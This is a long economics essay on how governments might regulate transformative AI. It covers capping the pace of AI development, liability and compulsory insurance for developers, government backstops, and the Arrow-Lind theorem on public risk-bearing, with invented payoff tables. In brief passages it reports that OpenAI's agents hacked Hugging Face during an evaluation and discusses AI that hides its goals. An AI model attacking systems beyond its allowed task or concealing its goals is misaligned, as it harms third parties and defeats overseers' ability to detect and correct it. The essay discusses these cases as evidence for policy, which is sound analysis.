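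Learning from use can also take a long time. In Business & Finance, Gans recalls Thomas Midgley Jr., who developed leaded gasoline and the refrigerant Freon. Leaded gasoline caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer, but people used both for decades before governments banned them. Gans still wants fears about AI to rest on more than speculation, because a pause would delay AI's benefits. His model also supports investing in ways to limit harm, such as better cybersecurity and social security. When adoption is reversible, such spending reduces the damage and therefore the need to rush AI into use just to learn about it.

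### When the developer knows more

These models assume that the regulator knows as much as the developer. In practice the developer usually learns more, and it has little reason to report bad news that might stop its work. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator that doesn't know what, if anything, a developer will learn or how quickly. They assume that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, and that nobody can undo its research. They then apply maximin to the developer's learning, looking for the rule with the best guaranteed result whatever the developer learns.

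One such rule charges a fixed fee for starting research and sets a hard limit on how far the research may go, with no extra tax before the limit. The fee is just low enough that a developer who expects to learn nothing will still take part. Because the developer pays no extra tax to continue, it stops early only after seeing bad news, when the more cautious regulator would also want it to stop. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", when the developer is just hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. For example, each month without a disaster might encourage a developer just enough to carry on. Under a wide class of rules without a hard limit, the regulator's worst-case losses have no upper bound.

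However, the limit also stops a developer that has excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell whether it is strongly or weakly optimistic. If the regulator is learning too, it should move the limit, but only in response to its own evidence, which makes expertise within government very valuable.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It caps the developer at that pace and revises the cap as it learns. Below the cap, the developer can choose its own pace and pays nothing.

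The proof starts with a developer that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator then can't do better than its own plan, and the cap guarantees at least that result. If the developer learns something that makes it go slower than the cap, the regulator is no worse off, because the developer is more willing to gamble and anything that makes it hold back is a good reason for the regulator to hold back too. If the technology has finitely many levels, the cap is also the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never leaves the regulator with a reason to replace it later with a better one.

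In the release example, suppose that only use reveals whether the technology is good, and that the regulator caps use in the first period at one-fifth of full scale. The developer either knows no more than the regulator or has already found out whether the technology is good.

*Society's average payoff, in the same invented units.*

| Rule | Developer knows nothing extra | Developer knows the truth |
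|---|---:|---:|
| No cap | 4 | 16 |
| Cap at one-fifth, then adjust | 7.2 | 9.6 |

A developer that knows the truth never releases a bad technology, because it would lose 15 itself, so the cap only delays good ones. The cap raises the guaranteed result from 4 to 7.2, but if the regulator thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the developer knows the truth, no cap is better on average. AI developers don't seem that well informed. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which suggests developers can still misjudge what their systems will do. A cap therefore looks more sensible for frontier AI than for a technology whose makers understand it well.

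Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open the hardest questions, which are where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. Their earlier paper suggests the amount of computation used in training as one measure of how far AI has advanced, but better algorithms can make an AI more capable without more computation. The model also has only one developer, so it doesn't cover what to do about a rival in another country.

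In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by building them. These good results are only weak evidence that the advice was wrong at the time. In the release example, immediate full release turns out well four times out of five, even though waiting for good information is worth twice as much.

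### When waiting costs too much

Waiting gives up the benefits the technology would have produced in the meantime. In the example, waiting avoids an expected loss of 12 but gives up expected benefits of 8. The rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, is to invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If a good technology yielded more than 15 a period instead of 10, society should release the technology fully right away.

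Inaction can be irreversible too, so keeping options open requires asking which options each choice closes, including the choice to wait. People who die waiting for a cure can't benefit from it, and a country that drives its AI industry abroad may not get it back. The OECD recognizes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that benefits as well as costs can be irreversible. If waiting in the example carried a 7% chance of a separate loss of 60, which immediate release would prevent, full release would be the better choice.

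Regulators may also fail to use what they learn. Suppose officials allow the one-fifth release and it reveals whether the technology is good or bad. The trial is worth 7.2 only if they then expand a good technology and stop a bad one. If they leave the cap in place whatever the result, the trial is worth 0.8, less than immediate full release. If they lift the cap whatever the result, it is worth −2.4. Sarma and colleagues observe that no single AI milestone has changed policy dramatically, which is a serious problem for this approach.

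### Rivals and the option to wait

A firm can wait only if the opportunity will still be there. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to preempt competitors, for example when the market has room for only one firm. The option to wait is worth less the sooner a rival might enter.

Preemption can make even a fairly responsible firm rush. A firm that bears three-quarters of the loss in the release example would wait if it had no rival, because waiting to learn the truth is worth 8 and full release is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 45 = 7. If it has an identical rival and both wait, they share the later market and each gets 4. If only one releases the technology, it takes the whole market and gets 7, while the other gets nothing. If both release it, they share the market and the loss, and each gets 3.5.

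Each firm does better by releasing the technology, whatever the other does. So both release it, and each gets 3.5 instead of the 4 it would get if both waited, while society gets 4 instead of 8. Making the firms bear more of the loss would help. A rule that makes both wait would also help, and it would leave both firms better off.

The pressure to release early is weaker for a firm with a long lead or with something that rivals can't copy, such as a patent. It is also weaker if everyone can learn from the first release, because a firm that waits can then benefit from its rival's mistakes if there are still customers left to win.

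### Which options to keep

Governments should put the most effort into AI decisions that they can't undo. They need much more evidence before allowing anyone to download a dangerous model than before running a one-year trial of AI in a tax office. If tests can reveal a risk, governments can pay for the tests or require developers to disclose the results. If a risk can only be discovered through use, they should start with trials small enough that they can accept the damage. Before each delay or trial begins, they should decide what evidence would lead them to expand or stop it.

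A government that keeps its options open can make planning harder for firms. Pindyck argues that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do, because firms hold back when they can't predict the rules. Governments can reduce this problem by publishing the conditions under which they would change policy.

An AI developer can release a model in stages and keep the ability to withdraw it. If doing so would put the developer too far behind close rivals, it needs limits that apply to them too.

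Most other firms can wait more easily, because AI is likely to get better and cheaper and their customers may not leave over a year's delay. They can rent AI services instead of building their own and try them in one department first. Pindyck counts hiring and training workers as partly irreversible investments, and a firm that dismisses people faces the same costs if it has to replace them. A bank that stops hiring clerks for a year can start again fairly easily, but if it dismisses its most experienced staff before the AI has proved reliable, it may need years to rebuild their knowledge.

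## Making developers pay for the risk through liability and insurance

Firms rush AI into use partly because other people bear much of the harm. One remedy is to make AI developers compensate everyone they harm, so that they include those losses when they calculate profit. Even a small chance of an enormous bill would then count in their decisions, so they would need no special rule for extreme scenarios.

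The government also needs less information to use liability and insurance than to set Acemoglu and Lensman's tax on expected harm. Courts measure harm after it happens, while insurers estimate it in advance to set premiums and lose money if their estimates are too low. The developer can then work out for itself which precautions are worth their cost.

Liability can't cover every harm from transformative AI. A company that sells a better product owes nothing to people who lose their jobs as a result, so liability would do little about mass unemployment on the steady trajectory. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that courts struggle with harms that are spread thinly across many people or have no clear cause. Liability is better suited to accidents with identifiable victims, if the developer can pay them.

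### A firm that can't pay

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed what he called the judgment-proof problem. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. If a court orders a small company to pay $1 trillion, the victims will collect only what the company owns, so liability doesn't fully deter such a firm.

The invented payoffs for carrying on, preparing and restricting illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose a single developer now makes the choice. It keeps the gains on the slow and steady trajectories, and in a take-off it is liable for other people's losses. It has assets worth 10, so it can't lose more than that.

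*Payoffs to a developer that can lose at most 10, in the same invented units.*

| Action | Slow | Steady | Take-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Prepare | 8 | 19 | −10 |
| Restrict now | 0 | −5 | −10 |

Preparing no longer benefits the developer, however likely take-off is. It would cut the damage from 100 to 30, but the developer loses 10 whether or not it prepares, so even one that gave take-off a 90% chance would carry on without preparing.

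Insurance can correct this. If the law requires the developer to insure the whole harm, and take-off has a 5% chance, an insurer that charges just enough to cover its expected claims will set the premium at 100 × 0.05 = 5 if the developer carries on and 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 if it prepares. The developer pays the premium in advance, with money it has. Its expected payoffs are now the same as society's, so it prepares.

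*The developer's expected payoff if take-off has a 5% chance.*

| Action | No insurance | Full cover, premium depends on the action | Full cover, premium always 5 | Cover limited to 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 15.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Prepare | 14.1 | 13.1 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Restrict now | −3.7 | −3.9 | −8.2 | −3.9 |

The last two columns show two ways insurance can fail. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has prepared and charges 5 regardless, the developer saves nothing by preparing, so it carries on. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. If victims can collect no more than 30, the premium is 1.5 whether or not the developer prepares, so it also carries on. This developer would prepare only if the cover reached about 55. Partial insurance may therefore do nothing to encourage precautions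 that make a disaster smaller but still leave it above the limit, though it does encourage precautions that make a disaster less likely, because those lower the premium whatever the limit is.

Even a developer that can pay for all the harm it causes may not choose what is best for society, because it usually collects only part of the benefit. If it kept half of the gains and costs on the slow and steady trajectories but was liable for the whole loss in a take-off, it would restrict once the chance of take-off passed 38%, although society would do better to wait until 55%.

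Trout, who works for an AI insurer, cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that the judgment-proof problem exists and that compulsory insurance can help. But he was surprised to find that the judgment-proof problem probably isn't the main one with AI developers. He tested whether they could pay a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Several startups plausibly couldn't, although Anthropic might have been able to raise the money. Anthropic's revenue has since grown from about $2 billion a year, by Trout's figure, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

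Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence distort their decisions more than the lack of such a reserve does. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but less convincing for the catastrophes that worry governments most. At $10 million per life, 110,000 deaths amount to $1.1 trillion, more than the net assets of any developer Trout considered. So insurers can cover losses that the largest developers could pay for anyway, but no developer could pay in full for losses beyond that range.

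### Strict liability and near misses

American courts usually apply a negligence rule, under which victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If a court regards preparing as reasonable care, a developer that prepares owes nothing in a take-off, though society still loses 30. The developer then has no reason to restrict, however likely take-off becomes. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so a developer with enough money to pay would restrict when the probability of take-off is above 55%, as society should. Victims also don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when the technology is new and the developer holds most of the evidence.

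Neither rule helps with a catastrophe that nobody could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers for such risks earlier, through punitive damages, which a victim receives on top of compensation. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the developer would also pay for the larger risk it took.

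Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the catastrophe happened, the developer would never pay for most of the harm. But suppose the same fault has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. To charge the developer for the catastrophic risk, a court would need to add $1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion to the damages for the small accident. The developer would then face an expected charge of $1 billion before it released the system, equal to the expected harm to everyone else.

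This might apply to incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A court could award Hugging Face compensation for its losses and then ask what greater harm OpenAI had risked.

The court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. A commentary for the research institute LawAI calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge". Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The commentary argues that state courts could drop that requirement on their own, since the damages would be meant to deter harm that compensation alone doesn't. Legislatures could also change the rule, which would give developers clearer notice.

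The proposal depends on near misses. If the chance of a small accident in the example were 1% instead of 10%, the court would have to charge $100 billion, and the developer might be judgment-proof again. If there were no small accident, the court could not charge anything. According to a blog post for LawAI, liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. An AI that hides its goals, as Kokotajlo fears, poses this kind of risk. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. To discourage this, courts would have to charge the most for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

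Liability also does little about the race between developers. A company that advances the frontier may push its rivals to take more risks, but according to the blog post, holding that company responsible for their actions is neither appropriate nor feasible.

### Compulsory cover and shared pools

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance for harm it would never have to pay for, so the law would have to require insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a talk by Weil, combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

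Trout expects little from a law that makes many companies buy about $100 million of general AI cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. He prefers a law that applies to the few developers at the frontier, requires at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and bars developers from using their own subsidiaries as insurers.

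That would be expensive. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the limit each year, and that the market would probably fail at limits much above $500 million. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit. A 10% premium would pay for a full claim once a decade, even before investment income. On $2 billion of cover, it would cost $200 million a year, or 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue for half a year. The leading developers could afford this if insurers were willing to sell that much cover.

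Trout suggests developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual returns surplus premiums to its members, can borrow engineers from them, and has reason to pay for safety research that benefits them all. If developers can't agree to form one, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint association.

Two billion dollars is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe, so the premium would reflect little of that harm. Much of the benefit would have to come from the conditions insurers set before selling a policy. Cyber insurers often require customers to log in with more than a password, and an AI insurer could require particular defenses or outside tests. According to another LawAI post, once insurers have sold a policy, they profit directly from every accident they help prevent. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training and tracked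 how people drive.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would be good at this with AI, because cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure each customer is. Trout accepts that insurers may have to set premiums by crude measures such as a developer's size and the industries it serves. Such premiums would discourage risky business in general but wouldn't reward the more careful of two similar developers. In a take-off, the cases that matter most are those where a developer can't pay or where one shock hits many policyholders at once. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that largely defends compulsory cover, concedes that it leaves gaps in both.

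### Nuclear power and terrorism

The United States has twice created insurance markets for disasters that private insurers wouldn't cover alone. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy the private cover available, then $60 million, and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. It capped total liability at $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge on the industry.

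The scheme now has two layers:

- **Private insurance** pays the first $500 million of harm from an accident at any plant.
- **The owners of all the country's reactors** pay the next part, up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. This would raise roughly $15 billion.

Liability is capped at about $16 billion, though Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims. The largest claims followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs, and the second layer of coverage has never paid out.

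The private insurers seem to have judged the danger well. Trout cites a 1981 study that used their premiums to infer that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the official estimate was once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums also include costs and a margin for the unknown, so the insurers may have been more cautious than farsighted, but their caution served the public better than the official estimate did. The insurers also inspect each plant and charge more for the worse ones, and their ratings agree fairly well with the government regulator's.

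Their record also shows how little risk private insurers will take. Adjusted for inflation, the cover they offer is not substantially greater than in 1957. The cap is also so low that victims or taxpayers would pay most of the cost of an American accident on the scale of Fukushima. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and cleanup after that accident would cost about ¥13.5 trillion, then over $100 billion.

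AI has far fewer companies to share the second layer. Five leading developers would each have to promise $3 billion to raise $15 billion. But each would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, and that incentive might be more valuable than the money.

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and the price per dollar of coverage for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

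Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* takes as a model for AI. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares very large losses. Under the current rules, it pays only if an attack costs insurers more than $200 million in total. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to $100 billion a year for the whole program. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million.

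The program paid no claims in its first two decades, so keeping cover available has cost taxpayers almost nothing so far. But the government charges nothing in advance. It can recover some of its money afterwards through a surcharge on all business policies, so careful and careless building owners pay alike. That matters little for terrorism, because a building's owner doesn't plan the attack. An AI developer has far more control over whether its product causes a disaster, so Price-Anderson is the better model.

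### Insurers retreat from AI

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI by default because the policies didn't mention it. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the harm seen up to late 2025, such as false answers from chatbots and copyright infringement. Those policies almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and therefore many of the worst scenarios.

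Insurers are now withdrawing some of the ordinary cover too. In 2025 AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. According to *The coverage gap*, Berkley's wording would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in products that merely contain it. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet but wanted the option.

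In January 2026 the company that drafts the standard forms for most American general liability insurance introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the broadest one, which removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Another excludes only claims such as defamation, and a third applies to harm from products and completed work. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that by August more insurers were filing requests with regulators to use these forms. A filing doesn't mean that an insurer has adopted an exclusion, so the number of filings overstates how much cover has disappeared.

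Other insurers see an opportunity. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that some policies now explicitly cover AI losses, while others exclude them or leave the question open. In 2025, for example, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling businesses cover for costly chatbot mistakes. *Underwriting the state* cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which nine in ten wanted explicit AI cover. But these policies mostly cover ordinary failures at companies that use AI, so they don't make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

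In the prospectus for its planned share sale, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the expertise. The company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

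Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what cover insurers have offered it. Insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic has also promised to compensate some customers for certain claims without any upper limit, but they can recover only as much as Anthropic is able to pay.

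A prospectus exists to protect investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. If developers had to pay the full cost of harm to the public, the first prospectus would cover most of those risks, because investors would bear the losses too.

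### Why private cover stops short

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each of which has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. It expects ten claims a year, worth $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, $200 million is enough to pay them in more than 99% of years. Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model, so their losses all happen at once. The insurer pays nothing in most years, but one year in a hundred it owes $10 billion. The average is still $100 million a year. But if investors want an extra 5% a year for keeping $10 billion at risk, that adds $500 million a year to the premiums.

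Cyber insurers already face the risk that one event will hit many of their customers at once. FDD (2025), a memo from a Washington think tank, contrasts them with home insurers, who can cover houses in both Ohio and Florida because one hurricane won't hit both. A cyberattack can hit customers of any size, in any place and industry. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of the same danger with AI because so many businesses depend on a few models. Even within one company, an AI can repeat a mistake and cause thousands of claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices.

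Insurers also have little experience to use in setting prices, and GovAI adds that AI changes so quickly that records of past claims may soon be out of date. This is a serious obstacle, though insurers can sometimes manage without much data, as they did with nuclear power. Trout finds that they do reasonably well with dangers they have anticipated and badly with others. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while many business insurers had never considered long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI insurers know they should worry about catastrophes, but they may fail to anticipate the ones that occur.

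Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. Investors earn high interest, but if a disaster defined in advance occurs, they lose some or all of their money, which goes to pay claims. The bonds' price would also give the public a running estimate of the danger. However, investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane doesn't usually bring down the stock market. An AI catastrophe could easily cause losses on the bonds and bring down the stock market too, so investors would probably demand much more interest.

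None of this makes developers pay in full for the worst outcomes, because an insurer can't pay out more than it has either. If an insurer with $20 billion to pay claims covers a disaster that does $2 trillion of damage, its premiums need to cover only 1% of the harm. For extinction, the premium that covers expected payouts is zero, since nobody would be left to file a claim. Premiums in a perfectly competitive market would therefore give developers no reason to reduce the risk of extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also prevent larger ones. They may, but Weil's use of near misses relies on the same assumption, and both fail for the same kinds of AI.

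### Missing cover or subsidized danger

A backstop is a government's promise, stated or assumed, to cover losses beyond what private parties can pay. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, September 2026), Allen recommends phasing in an AI backstop modeled on Price-Anderson. The paper also recommends a database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the evidence they lack. Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI.

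The case for a government backstop is that it would let private insurers cover the losses they can bear. An insurer whose losses are capped at $500 million can sell a policy it would otherwise refuse. A government can also spread a very large loss across its taxpayers, and it would probably help the victims of an AI catastrophe even if it hadn't promised to. If developers already expect that help, they have a backstop for free. An explicit backstop would at least let the government set conditions and charge for it.

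Whether the government charges for its backstop can decide whether the developer prepares. Suppose that private insurers cover the first 20 units of harm from the developer in the example, and the government covers the rest. With a 5% chance of take-off, the private premium is 20 × 0.05 = 1 whether the developer carries on or prepares. A fair charge for the government's layer would be 80 × 0.05 = 4 if the developer carries on and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 if it prepares. If the developer has to pay this charge, it prepares. If the backstop is free, the developer carries on, and the public pays to insure a danger that could have been avoided.

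Trout likewise thinks that a well-designed backstop could work as a tax on harm that nobody can insure, but that a poorly designed one would encourage recklessness. The government could even charge developers for the risk of extinction and spend the money on safety, although it would never pay a claim. To set the charge, officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a task that liability was supposed to leave to courts and insurers.

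The argument for a free or cheap government backstop is much stronger for companies that use AI than for those that develop the most powerful models. A hospital that can't insure an AI scheduling system has little influence over whether the underlying model fails at thousands of other hospitals on the same day, but the model's developer has a great deal. The government could support insurance for the hospital and still make the developer pay for the risk.

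An auction could help settle the question. Before promising to cover, say, $10 billion of losses above the private limit, the government could invite insurers and bond investors to bid to cover a small share of those losses. If they would do so for 4% of the covered amount a year and the government planned to charge developers 1%, the difference would be worth $300 million a year to developers on the full $10 billion. Part of that difference might only reflect investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks. If nobody bid at any price, the government would learn that private cover was unavailable, but not whether the danger was large or just hard to measure.

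The price each developer pays for insurance would be more informative. If private insurers charged careful developers much less than careless ones, and sold more cover once a government backstop limited insurers' losses, the backstop would be filling a gap in the market. It would be subsidizing dangerous development if developers' share prices jumped when the government announced it, their spending on safety fell, and insurers passed as much risk as they could to the taxpayer. Insurers haven't yet sold developers enough catastrophe cover for anyone to make these comparisons. Until they do, a government that offers a backstop should keep it small, charge for it and require outside inspections.

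## Whether governments should bear risk differently from firms

A government that backs AI insurance accepts losses that private insurers have refused to cover. Some economists would say it should do so readily, because it can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers. Others would say it should be more careful than any insurer, because no one would cover its own losses. Much of the disagreement between approaches to AI policy is about how willing a government should be to bear risk. A government that compares policies only by expected dollars acts as if it were indifferent to risk, while one that follows maximin, choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, acts as if it were more risk-averse than almost any firm.

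### Spreading a risk over taxpayers

The best-known argument for boldness is a theorem that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published in 1970. It concerns the risk premium, which is how much a person would give up to swap a risky payoff for its average. The derivation is short:

1. A public project has an uncertain return with standard deviation σ, which measures how far the result typically falls from the average. The government shares the return equally among *n* taxpayers, so each share has a standard deviation of σ/*n*.
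2. For a small gamble, a person's risk premium is about ½ × *A* × the standard deviation squared, where *A* measures how much the person dislikes risk. Each taxpayer's premium is therefore about *A*σ²/(2*n*²).
3. Adding up the premiums of all *n* taxpayers gives *A*σ²/(2*n*). This is a constant divided by *n*, so it approaches zero as the population grows.

The second step assumes that the project's return is independent of the taxpayers' other income.

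Suppose an AI research program is equally likely to return $20 billion more than expected or $20 billion less. Its owners have average incomes of $60,000, and γ, which governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2. If a million people own the program, each stands to gain or lose $20,000, and together they would pay $6.7 billion to avoid the risk. If 150 million taxpayers own it, each stands to gain or lose $133, and they would pay about 30 cents each, or $44 million in total. The government can therefore go ahead with an expected profit far too small for the million owners to accept.

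*The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes a passage in which Arrow and Lind insisted that this result comes from spreading a risk over many people, not from pooling many investments. Other economists had already argued from pooling. Public funding of AI research can benefit from both. Suppose the government pays for 100 projects at $100 million each. Each has a one-in-ten chance of yielding $2 billion and otherwise yields nothing, so the government spends $10 billion and expects to get back $20 billion. A startup with only one of these projects will probably fail. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the government has only about a 2% chance of losing money.

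If all the projects rest on the same idea and succeed or fail together, the government has a 90% chance of losing its $10 billion. But that loss is $67 per taxpayer, and the total risk premium is still only about $400 million, which is small next to an expected profit of $10 billion.

### Markets spread risk too

The million owners in the example are cautious because each has a lot at stake in one program. Stock market investors can instead own small pieces of thousands of companies. For this reason, economists including Jack Hirshleifer, in *Investment Decision Under Uncertainty* (1966), wanted governments to judge risky projects by market prices, as private investors do.

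Lucas and Phaup (2010), in *The Cost of Risk to the Government and Its Implications*, review the evidence on whether investors demand a higher return for risks they could avoid by diversifying. Arrow and Lind had suspected that they do, but most later studies found that such risks explain little or none of the difference in returns between stocks. So a large listed company can be almost as willing as a government to take risks on research whose success does not depend on the rest of the economy.

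Lucas and Phaup also reject the common idea that risk costs a government nothing because it can borrow cheaply. In their example, the government borrows $100 at 5% and buys shares that rise 20% in a boom or fall 2% in a recession. It gains $15 in a boom but is $7 short in a recession, which it must cover through higher taxes, lower spending or more debt. Taxpayers are in effect shareholders who borrowed to invest, and they lose money when they can least afford to. Lucas complains elsewhere that most policymakers leave the cost of risk out of public decisions.

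Markets sometimes share risk badly. A founder with all their savings in one startup can't diversify, and lenders may turn away small firms they can't judge. But *Asymmetric Information Risk Aversion and Capital Market Efficiency*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, argues that problems like these don't plausibly explain why private investors would take too few risks. A better reason for governments to fund AI research is that whoever discovers a new safety technique earns little if any developer can copy it, even if the market spreads risk well.

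### Risks that stay the same or grow

According to Lucas and Phaup, the economist Agnar Sandmo pointed out in 1972 that the two sides made different assumptions. Arrow and Lind assumed that returns on public projects are unrelated to returns on private ones, while Hirshleifer assumed that each type of public project has a private industry whose returns rise and fall with it. Sandmo thought Hirshleifer's assumption fitted modern economies better.

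Baumstark and Gollier, in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, likewise accept the theorem only for benefits that are independent of economy-wide risk. If a project pays most when taxpayers are already doing well, each taxpayer's risk premium includes an extra term, *A* times the covariance between their share of the project and their other income (how much the two move together). Adding taxpayers makes each person's extra term smaller, but the total stays the same because there are more terms to add up.

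In 1973 Anthony Fisher raised a more serious problem, using environmental harm as his example. When a factory pollutes a city's air, a newcomer who breathes it doesn't leave less pollution for everyone else. Every resident suffers the full harm, so the total risk premium grows with the population. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, make the same point about public goods, whose benefits people don't divide among themselves.

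*Total risk premium in three invented cases.*

| Risk | 1 million people | 150 million people |
|---|---:|---:|
| $20 billion either way, shared equally and independent of other income | $6.7 billion | $44 million |
| The same, but partly moving with national income | $7.3 billion | $640 million |
| $20,000 either way for every person | $6.7 billion | $1 trillion |

The middle row assumes that incomes typically vary by 3% and that their correlation with the project's return is 0.5.

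### Funding research and tolerating a catastrophe

Despite these objections, the theorem mostly holds for public funding of many AI research projects. Commercial AI research will probably pay best in a boom caused by AI, when taxpayers need the money least. The government should therefore require a higher return, but on the numbers above the increase is hundreds of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the hundred projects' expected profit of $10 billion.

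Foldes and Rees identify another weakness, which is that gains and losses often fall on small groups. If a research program leads to software that replaces insurance clerks, each clerk who is replaced loses a salary rather than $133. Arrow and Lind avoided this problem by assuming that the government taxes away all the benefits and compensates all the losses, which they admitted was unrealistic. Foldes and Rees also show that ordinary taxes can link a project's returns to people's other income even when the two were initially independent. They conclude that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. For research funding, though, the government can solve much of the problem by compensating the people who lose.

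Spreading risk across more taxpayers doesn't help when a catastrophe would hit everyone, because each additional taxpayer has the same loss to bear. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone loses half their income. The expected loss is $300 for someone with an income of $60,000, but with a γ of 2 that person would pay $594 to avoid the risk. For 150 million such people, that adds a risk premium of $44 billion to an expected loss of $45 billion. If the catastrophe took 90% of everyone's income, the expected loss would be $540 per person and each would pay about $4,950 to avoid it. A government also can't compensate people for a loss that the whole country has suffered, and deaths can't be shared among taxpayers as financial losses can.

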